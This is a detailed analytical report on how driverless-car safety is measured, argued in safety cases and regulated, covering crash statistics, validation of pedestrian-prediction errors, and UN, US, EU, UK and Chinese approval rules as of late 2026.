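Tesla's robotaxi service began after the study period, so the results don't include its cars. Crash rates for Tesla's supervised system are not a substitute, because they reflect the driver's interventions as well as the software. Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go mostly drive where NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply, so the US data contain almost no information about them.

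Waymo's results may not apply to its competitors. Cruise, for example, had 41 possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation. If the five million miles that Cruise claimed in 2023 were all driverless, its rate was about 8 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate in the IIHS study and six times Waymo's. This estimate is crude, and nearly 80% of the crashes were in San Francisco, where driving is difficult.

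Jang was able to include every company by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Among driverless crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. However, a low share of one crash type doesn't necessarily mean a low rate. A company with four times the human crash rate for every type would have the same mix as human drivers.

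The federal data can mislead even in this limited comparison. Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only "none" will study almost only Waymo. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies also tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving.

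### How a good average can hide a recurring error

An overall crash rate mostly reflects common scenes, so it can hide poor performance in rare ones. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.02 where a police officer is directing traffic. A robotaxi has 0.1 in those scenes and 0.7 in all others. Its overall rate of 0.8 is 80% lower than the human rate, although its rate where police are directing traffic is five times as high.

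Waymo's own figures show 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its cars are usually the ones struck from behind. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, they rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. They were rear-ended at a rate 40% below the human rate, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Unnecessary braking could have contributed to some of these crashes, though the counts can't show how often it did.

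Rare scenes also provide too few chances to detect a problem. If a fleet meets an officer directing traffic once every 50,000 miles (another invented figure), 271.3 million miles would include about 5,400 such encounters. Even if none led to a crash, the rule of three would rule out only crash rates above about one in 1,800 encounters. After a software change that affects these scenes, the developer would have to start counting again.

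Some dangerous errors don't affect crash rates. When Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, they hit nobody, so the incidents didn't appear in the company's injury figures. A company that monitored only crashes would have missed the problem until a car hit a child.

### Disengagement reports

California requires companies testing automated cars there to report each disengagement, when the system switches off or the test driver takes over. These reports are one source of data on errors that don't end in a crash. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted the reports from 2022 and 2023 by cause in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation.

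| Cause | Share of reports with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| Perception | 17% |
| System, such as hardware | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Working out the car's own position | 9% |
| Outside the driving system | 1% |

Wrong estimates of how other road users would behave were among the most common specific problems. That fits the crashes and recalls, but the percentages deserve little weight. Companies gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports, and the state supplied no standard categories, so the ranking may partly reflect which stock phrases the busiest testers used. Khan and colleagues also warn that their categories describe surface problems rather than root causes.

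The number of disengagements is an even worse measure of safety. Human drivers initiated 86% of them, sometimes only as a precaution, so a company that tells its drivers to take over early will look worse than one that lets the car continue into danger. Disengagement reports would be more useful if they gave the paths the software predicted for the other road user and the path that road user took.

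## Deciding whether a system is ready for release

Before release in a city, a developer has no driverless crash record there, so it has to base its decision on recordings, simulations, track tests and supervised driving. There is no agreed pass mark. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study covering several companies, found that the decision depends on requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. A developer can also choose an option between release and rejection, such as narrowing the ODD or doing more testing.

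### How a safety case works

Waymo, Aurora, Zoox and others organise their evidence in a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use and setting. The argument explains why the evidence supports that claim.

If a developer claims that harmful mispredictions of pedestrians are acceptably rare in a city, it has to define those terms before anyone can check the claim. "Harmful" could mean that the error would make the car choose a path or speed that endangers the pedestrian, and "acceptably rare" could mean fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The developer also has to name the software version, streets and hours the claim covers. It can then divide the claim into parts that it can test.

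| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 in each kind of encounter | Predictions compared with what pedestrians did | Most encounters come from a few quiet streets |
| The tested encounters cover what happens in the city | Traffic surveys, crash records, the rate at which new situations turn up | The developer recorded only during school holidays |
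| A failsafe usually prevents injury after a harmful error | Deliberately injected errors | The planner and its checker share a blind spot |
| The company will notice if errors become more common | Monitoring and stop rules | The logs omit people the car never detected |

The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to neglect. A record of 30,000 encounters without a harmful error doesn't support a claim about driving at night if the developer collected all of them by day.

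Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals and connects each to its evidence. This makes missing pieces easy to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that the notation gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly criticizes developers who simply gather the documents that various standards require; even a complete set doesn't explain why the car is safe.

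### What the standards add

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* gives examples from trucking. Icy roads are known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off them. A truck carrying windmill blades would be unknown and unsafe for a developer who had never thought of such a load. Engineers try to discover the unknown dangers, then fix them or keep the vehicle away from them.

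Good results in familiar situations are therefore not enough to support the pedestrian claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) argues that a developer also needs sufficient confidence about the risk in situations it hasn't identified. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can roughly predict how often these will occur. It divides the number of kinds of encounter seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. In an invented example, if 60,000 encounters include 12 kinds that appeared only once, about 1 in 5,000 future encounters will be of a new kind. That is twice the permitted rate of harmful errors, so the claim would depend on the car handling at least half of these encounters safely.

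UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it calls for claims, argument and evidence throughout a system's life and doesn't prescribe any particular technology. ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, *Road vehicles …*, 2025) is closer to a guide for the whole development process. It covers how to set risk criteria, validate a system by calculating collision rates, monitor cars in service and manage changes, and it has an annex on AI.

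None of these documents supplies the number 1 in 10,000. The developer still has to choose a limit and defend it.

### How Waymo and Aurora decide

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses before a release. Among other things, they cover collision avoidance tests, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic law, cars stopping where they shouldn't, cybersecurity and monitoring after launch. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new vehicles and new cities.

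One criterion focuses on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Waymo's reviewers collect notable events involving these people from all the other tests, look for clusters, and compare the car's performance with targets that depend on the setting. Another criterion compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. The prediction combines actual collisions with those that simulation suggests would have happened.

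Each method has an owner who reports the results. A committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and a safety board makes it. The board also decides how quickly to roll out the new software across the fleet and how many miles the cars may drive in each city. Capping the mileage limits the harm from an error that the tests missed.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but doesn't include them in the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure, so the board weighs the criteria qualitatively. This approach is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell how poor a result for pedestrians would have to be to stop a release. According to the paper, no criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked deployments.

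Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use, such as trucks with an operator on board or driverless trucks on one route. When the system passes the test for a requirement, Aurora closes the corresponding claim. If it doesn't pass, a board of senior leaders either accepts the risk or has it reduced or resolved. Aurora requires a completed safety case before a driverless launch. A completed case can include failed tests, because the board can accept a risk, so this requirement is not necessarily stricter than Waymo's overall judgement.

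Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving heavy trucks that happened between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and Aurora says the software would have prevented all 29. This is useful evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but it is little evidence about whether the software makes different mistakes of its own.

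### Counting encounters in a new city

The numbers in this example plan are invented unless a source is named. A developer has 50 cars, each driving ten hours a day, averaging 15 mph and meeting 20 pedestrians an hour whom it has to take into account. Each day, the fleet drives 7,500 miles and has 10,000 of these encounters.

An encounter lasts for as long as a pedestrian's movements could affect what the car should do. The developer counts each encounter once, however many predictions the car makes during it. Otherwise, at ten predictions a second, a pedestrian who waited at the kerb for 20 seconds would be counted 200 times.

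| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle or pram, person working in the road |
| Manoeuvre | Waits, uses a crosswalk, crosses elsewhere, walks along the road, turns back, gets out of a vehicle |
| Light | Day, low sun, dark |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Visibility | In full view, partly hidden, emerges from behind something |

These values give 1,080 combinations, far too many to test separately. The developer might merge them into 40 categories, keeping combinations separate where errors are likely to differ or the person is especially vulnerable. It would need a separate claim, with its own categories, for other road users such as scooter riders. It should settle the categories before it sees the results, because merging a category where the system performs badly with one where it performs well can hide the problem.

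By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a harmful error. But a system exactly at the limit would still have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it were at the limit in all 40 categories, the chance that it would pass at least one of them by luck would be 87%. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the categories, which leaves 0.125% for each. The number of clean encounters needed per category is then

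n = ln(0.00125) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 67,000

or about 2.7 million in total. The fleet would need almost nine months to collect them even if they were spread evenly. With all 1,080 combinations, it would need nearly 30 years.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If it makes one harmful error per 100,000 encounters on average, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 49% chance of making at least one in 67,000. The developer could instead allow one error and require about 90,000 encounters, or allow two and require about 110,000. The developer has to choose before the test starts, because extending it only after an error gives the system an extra chance to pass.

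The encounters also have to be independent. If each junction supplies 50 encounters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 67,000 encounters count as only about 11,000 independent ones. Recording at many junctions therefore helps more than recording for longer at a few.

### Deciding which errors are harmful

For each encounter with a pedestrian, the developer can compare the car's plan with the path the pedestrian took. The developer might count the prediction as harmful if following the plan would have brought the car within a metre of the pedestrian, or if avoiding that would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². Unlike average distance scores, this measure excludes the many prediction errors that don't matter.

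People need to review the raw camera and lidar recordings in addition to comparing plans with the car's own log, because someone the car never detected won't be in the log. If the review catches only 80% of harmful errors, the developer needs about 84,000 clean encounters instead of 67,000.

At the limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, this fleet would make one such error a day, or one every 7,500 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, or one every 2.9 million miles. For the fleet to match that rate, failsafes and the pedestrians' own reactions would have to prevent injury in all but about 1 in 390 of those errors. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is therefore acceptable only if the failsafes work very well.

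### Encounters too rare to count

A category that accounts for a tenth of encounters reaches 67,000 encounters in 67 days. One that accounts for 1 in 10,000 occurs once a day, so it would take more than 180 years to reach the same number. The developer can't wait that long, and shouldn't want to test the system on real people.

Aurora stages scenes on a closed track with pedestrians lying in a traffic lane, a situation its trucks had never encountered on public roads. People lie along the lane, across it or diagonally, and Aurora uses the recordings to train its software. A developer that does this needs separate scenes for testing, because the software may handle the scenes it trained on but fail on similar ones. Simulation can vary the person's position, clothing and distance thousands of times.

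Simulated encounters don't replace real ones one for one. If 67,000 simulated children cross safely, the developer has shown only that the car copes with children as the simulator models them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) assesses ways to reduce validation driving against four criteria, one of which is how they might produce a misleading result, for example by oversimplifying scenarios or leaving out critical risks.

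The developer could also accept a less strict limit for rare situations. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters, a harmful error rate of 1 in 100 within it adds only one error per million encounters overall. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, which is feasible on a track. But applying the same reasoning to wheelchair users would allow the car to endanger them 100 times as often as other people because there are fewer of them. The developer should probably loosen the limit only for unusual events, and never for an identifiable group of people. If the car can't meet the stricter limit for such a group, the developer can make it slow down near them.

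### Injecting wrong predictions

To test the failsafes, engineers corrupt the planner's inputs and check that the right layer responds. They can run most of these tests in simulation and repeat a sample of them on a track with mannequins.

| Injected error | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The chance of crossing is set to zero for someone who then crosses | The independent collision check rejects the path |
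| A detected pedestrian disappears from the planner's data for one second | A check with its own perception still detects her |
| The label switches between "pedestrian" and "other" | The tracker keeps her earlier positions |
| Predictions arrive half a second late | The car notices the delay and slows down |
| After a collision, the car has the wrong position for the person it hit | The car stays where it is |
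| A remote assistant wrongly says that nobody is crossing | The car gives priority to its own detection |

The engineers should also run the tests with one failsafe layer switched off at a time. If the collision check catches every injected error, the emergency braking behind it never activates and so remains untested. They also need runs without injected errors, to count how often the failsafes brake unnecessarily.

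In the example, the failsafes may miss no more than about 1 in 390 harmful errors. Showing this with 95% confidence takes nearly 1,200 independent trials without a failure. The trials are informative only if the injected errors resemble real ones. For example, low sun might hide a pedestrian from both the planner and the checker. If engineers simulate this error by deleting her from the planner's data in a scene with perfect light, the checker will detect her and pass a test it would have failed in low sun. A better test reuses real mispredictions together with the sensor data that caused them, so that whatever caused the planner's error may also affect the checker.

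### From silent driving to empty cars

| Stage | Who drives | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A person, while the system makes plans that nobody carries out | Common categories meet their limits |
| Supervised | The system, with a trained driver ready to take over | Simulations of each takeover show no collision with a pedestrian |
| Empty | The system, on chosen streets by day at up to 25 mph | 50,000 miles without triggering a stop rule |
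| With passengers | The system, with mileage caps that rise in steps | Each new area or condition passes its own tests |

Silent driving is the safest way to measure prediction errors in local traffic, but pedestrians are responding to the human driver. Supervised driving shows how they respond to the system, but it puts test drivers at risk. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch report that Waymo's and Zoox's test cars injured drivers dozens of times in a year, with injuries including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

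The developer drives the car empty mainly to find out whether the fallbacks and remote assistance work when nobody in the car can help. This removes the risk to passengers but not to pedestrians. Driving 50,000 miles without hitting anyone would not show that the car is safe, because by the rule of three it would rule out only rates above one collision in about 17,000 miles.

Some stop rules should apply after a single event, such as contact with a pedestrian or a failsafe that doesn't respond. Others can depend on a count. Suppose the developer pauses driving in a category after the second harmful error within 20,000 encounters. A system that makes one such error in 100,000 encounters would trigger the rule less than 2% of the time. A system exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 would trigger it 59% of the time, and one with ten times that error rate almost certainly would. With 40 categories,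 a system that met the one-in-100,000 rate in all of them would still have about a 50% chance of at least one needless pause. That seems acceptable if a pause means a few days of investigation. The developer should write these rules before it announces a launch date, because afterwards every pause will be expensive.

### After a software change

A developer that updates its software every few weeks can't spend nine months collecting new encounters each time, but it can run the new version on all 2.7 million recordings. If the new plans differ noticeably from the old ones in 2% of encounters, engineers have more than 50,000 to simulate and review. They should also repeat the tests with injected errors and carry out a shorter period of supervised driving.

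The recordings lose their value as a test as engineers fix the errors the system makes on them. The developer therefore needs to keep some recordings away from the engineers and add fresh ones for each release. Even with fresh data, a system can pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly. If a system is exactly at the limit and each update makes no real difference, it has a 40% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence at least once in ten attempts. The safety case should therefore record the failed attempts too.

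Fixes need the same treatment as any other change, as Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses shows.

### Average drivers or careful ones

The limit depends on which human drivers the car has to match. The best argument for using the average driver as the standard is that a car even slightly better than average prevents injuries when it replaces an average driver. This standard is also easier to measure.

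Supporters of a higher standard reply that a car could drive better than average and still drive worse than most sober people. The British government leans towards this view. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars match "careful and competent human drivers", judged by behaviour such as anticipating hazards. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a still higher standard, but the government argues that nobody has defined one and that demanding it would delay the safety benefits.

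In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to relying on any single average. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call those cars safe. He proposes several minimum requirements, and a company can't make up for missing one by exceeding another. They include a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars, defensive driving and no extra risk for any identifiable group. Once the cars meet them all, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

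Koopman's approach seems the best of these for a release decision. It keeps the average as a minimum, and it explains why the plan above tests 40 categories separately. But someone still has to decide how many requirements to set, and a long enough list could block a car that would have saved lives.

### Company judgement or outside audit

A company knows its system best, has all the data, and can stop a release the same day if a test goes badly. Waymo adds some independence by having its safety case written by people who didn't develop the methods it describes. But a company loses money when it delays a launch, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) says some of the voluntary safety reports companies file with NHTSA "read like marketing brochures".

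Some developers have begun using outside auditors. Gatik, which develops driverless delivery trucks, hired one to check parts of its safety case. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme, including interviews with staff, and found that it followed an industry guide and an ISO standard. As Waymo describes it, the audit covered how the company makes and manages its safety case and didn't test whether the cars are safe enough. Waymo announced the audit in the same month it finished installing the school bus fix, so a dangerous error can evidently occur despite a sound process.

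The strongest argument against relying on auditors is that they don't yet have good methods. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says that developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, but that systematic ways of evaluating them are still underdeveloped. An auditor may also depend on data that the company selected.

An auditor could still test the evidence for the pedestrian claim directly by secretly inserting 300 known harmful errors into the recordings that the company's reviewers check. If the reviewers found all 300, they would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar errors. The test would take days, and the auditor wouldn't need to understand the neural networks. The company would still make the release decision, but the auditor would also be judging its error count.

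### Whether delay costs lives

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives the classic argument for releasing early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every one. In one future, cars 10% safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, improved with experience and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000.

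The model assumes that cars improve faster if more of them are on the road, and that the public keeps accepting them after crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the work.

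The warning about a backlash still looks sound. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* reports a poll in which 41% of respondents wanted their town to ban self-driving cars and 28% wanted to allow them. It is also uncertain how many deaths the cars will prevent. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that Waymo needs to drive about a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on fatalities.

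Delaying release for more testing does very little harm in a single city but could do much more nationwide. If the 50 cars in the example started three months later, human drivers would cover about 675,000 miles in their place. At the US death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, that means less than a hundredth of a death. US road deaths last year totaled 36,640, according to The New Republic. If self-driving cars would eventually prevent half of them, a testing requirement that postponed the entire transition by three months would lead to about 4,600 more deaths.

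Developers can avoid much of that delay by testing in several cities at once and by reusing recordings, injected errors and track results wherever conditions are similar. Cutting the local tests would save little more time, and they are the most likely to reveal that pedestrians in the new city behave differently.

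## What approval rules require developers to show

In the EU, an authority must test and approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). New UN rules set out the same list of checks for both systems, but they don't oblige every country to carry them out.

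### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS) with matching technical requirements. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, voted for one of the two, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

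Voting for this regulation, which falls under a 1998 agreement, doesn't make it domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is then expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to explain in writing if it finds that it can't.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement between countries that mostly approve vehicles before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries recognise one another's approvals.

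Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

### What a developer would submit

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which claims that harmful mispredictions of pedestrians are rarer than 1 in 10,000, applies for approval under Regulation 185. It must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for finding and handling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. According to Sidley, the January draft called for periodic internal and external audits of this system. An auditor might check whether anyone is responsible for comparing predictions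 with what pedestrians did, and whether a bad result can stop a release.

The developer then submits its safety case, which must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human. A type-approval authority reviews the case, though countries that adopt the Global Technical Regulation instead can designate another assessor.

The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and public roads. Regulators will also audit whether the developer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech. An annex helps by listing behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

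A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires developers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. For example, a developer whose simulator gives the planner perfect labels must disclose this, and an assessor can then reject the results as evidence about an error like the one in Tempe.

The authority can also demand demonstrations or more tests. Under the same amendment, the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when someone conducts or requires such a test, so some approvals may not include one. Track tests are good at exposing false claims, but they provide weak evidence of a low error rate. If a car passes all of 20 track scenes, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%.

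The developer has to describe how the car responds to failures, whether by falling back to a mitigated risk condition, relying on redundant or diverse systems, or switching off some functions. A wrong prediction from working software may not count as a failure here. But the draft also said that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's software in Tempe would not have met that requirement, because Uber had ruled out hard braking where it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it.

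After approval, the developer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. The cars also need a data recorder, and the late amendment requires storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. That window would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, where the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the Cruise car came to rest almost nine seconds after it first touched the woman it dragged, so the recording would have ended too early unless the dragging triggered a second recording.

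Images don't show which path the software predicted. Sidley, Inside Global Tech and UN News all describe the monitoring and reporting duties, but none lists prediction error as a separate item. An authority may still see figures on prediction error, but mainly because a developer has chosen to base its safety case on them.

### What the UN rules leave open

No fixed formula defines "competent and careful". Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and treats no approach as better than another. A developer could therefore choose a reference driver that, like the one in Waymo's Santa Monica comparison, passes a school at the same speed as the automated car. The guidance isn't binding, and the World Forum won't vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance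 and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

UN working groups have begun discussing amendments. In papers for an October meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may struggle to reproduce the systems' decisions or find the cause of a crash. The UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. It also asked what a car should do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

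The European Commission suggested monitoring near misses and other warning signs as well as crashes. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883 on the same scale as AUROC. This kind of indicator measures how close vehicles came to each other, regardless of what the software predicted, so it might miss a case where a car mispredicts a pedestrian who then stops in time. But once authorities collect data on events without a crash, they could add harmful mispredictions fairly easily.

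Seven members of the World Forum, including the United States and China, proposed in November that the last drafts of these amendments be ready by January 2029.

### National rules in December 2026

| Rules | Status | Must developers report prediction error as such? | Must they demonstrate fallback? | Does anyone outside the company test the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Due in force around 30 January 2027 | Not listed as a separate item | Yes, in the safety case | The authority can require tests |
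| US, federal | No safety standard for ADS | No, only crashes | No | Not before release |
| California | Permits required | Partly, through disengagement reports during testing | The company certifies it | The state relies mainly on the company's tests |
| EU | In force since 2022, since amended | Not listed as a separate item | Yes | Yes, for type approval |
| UK | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules unfinished | Undecided | Undecided in detail | Government authorisation planned |
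| China | Mandatory standard applies from 1 July 2027 | Not listed as a separate item | Yes | Yes |

Sidley thinks the United States will "almost certainly" not copy the UN text into its regulations. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and it is hard to turn "drives as well as a careful person" into an objective test. Existing standards mostly cover vehicle equipment. For example, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a plan to adapt the brake standard to cars without pedals. Meeting such a standard can show that the brakes will stop the car, but not that the software will apply them for a pedestrian.

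A company needs no federal permission to remove the driver from a car that meets the ordinary standards. If the car doesn't meet them, for example because it has no pedals, the company can seek an exemption, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invites comments on how exemptions should work. NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. It is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and is taking comments until July 2027.

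Crash reporting is the main federal source of information on how self-driving cars perform. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed continuing it for three years with lighter requirements. In a later notice, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve a "reinstatement", which suggests the earlier approval had run out.

In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

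California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and a second agency licenses passenger services. State law requires the company to certify that the car can stop if its technology fails and nobody takes over. The DMV can act quickly once something goes wrong, as it did with Cruise's permit and Waymo's freeway trips. Its disengagement reports are the closest thing to an official record of prediction errors, but they cover only testing and omit any wrong prediction that didn't lead to a disengagement.

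**European Union.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for fully automated vehicles four years before the UN vote. It covers safety management, traffic scenarios, checks on simulation results and the data that manufacturers have to report once the vehicles are in use. The current version dates from 24 March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon. Member states still decide how approved vehicles may operate in local transport, so approval of the car doesn't automatically permit a taxi service.

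**United Kingdom.** Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government was still consulting in 2026 on the safety standard that cars will have to meet. The Act lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles and license the companies that run them without a driver. It also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States. If the inspectors get access to a car's predictions as well as video, they could trace an error as the NTSB did in Tempe.

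China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Level 4 car must be able to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

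*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, says that assessors review the manufacturer's safety file and then run confirmation tests. It also says that China's industry ministry considers the core requirements of the UN regulation fully covered. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads.

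Some cities are stricter about fallback than any national rule. Under measures that took effect in Shanghai on 30 October, companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars must send staff within 15 minutes when a car can't move. They also need one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo had about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars in February, though its assistants only answer questions, while safety officers supervise cars continuously. Shanghai's ratio would make far more people available if every car needed help at once, but it would also make a large service much more expensive.

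### Flexible arguments or fixed pass marks

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules, said in March that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the flexibility this leaves for innovation. Companies have an obvious interest in that flexibility, but AAMVA (2026), which represents North American motor vehicle administrators, also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

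The case for flexible rules is strongest where systems differ. A pass mark for prediction error would be hard to apply to an end-to-end model that outputs no predictions, and a low average error doesn't guarantee good driving. Developers can also tune their software to a published test, so passing it is weaker evidence than it would be for a human learner.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) takes the other side in its comments to NHTSA. According to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*, it wants clear, enforceable standards and says automated systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features". Such standards don't necessarily need a numerical pass mark, but they are enforceable only if some result counts as failing. Under the UN approach, two authorities could disagree about the same safety case and have no agreed measurement to settle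 it.

Mutual recognition makes this worse because an approval from one country counts in the others, so a developer could apply wherever the assessors are least critical. Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also covered countries that receive an approval, and the UK's representative replied that they covered only the authority granting it. A country with expert assessors may therefore have to accept an approval from a country without them.

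China is moving furthest towards fixed tests. A draft revision of its traffic law would require each type of automated vehicle to pass a traffic-rule compliance test run by a qualified outside institution. Officials opened a consultation on the test's content and methods in September. The test could catch a car that drives past a stopped school bus if it includes that scenario.

Regulators could set pass marks for situations that self-driving cars have already handled badly, such as a stopped school bus, a person under the car or a junction where the traffic lights are out, and rely on the safety case for everything else. To keep developers from tuning their software to the test, the regulator could choose the timing, positions and lighting at random on the day of the test. For the school bus, that might mean a few hundred simulated variations and a handful on a track, which is far less work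 than the months of driving a developer needs to support its broader claims.
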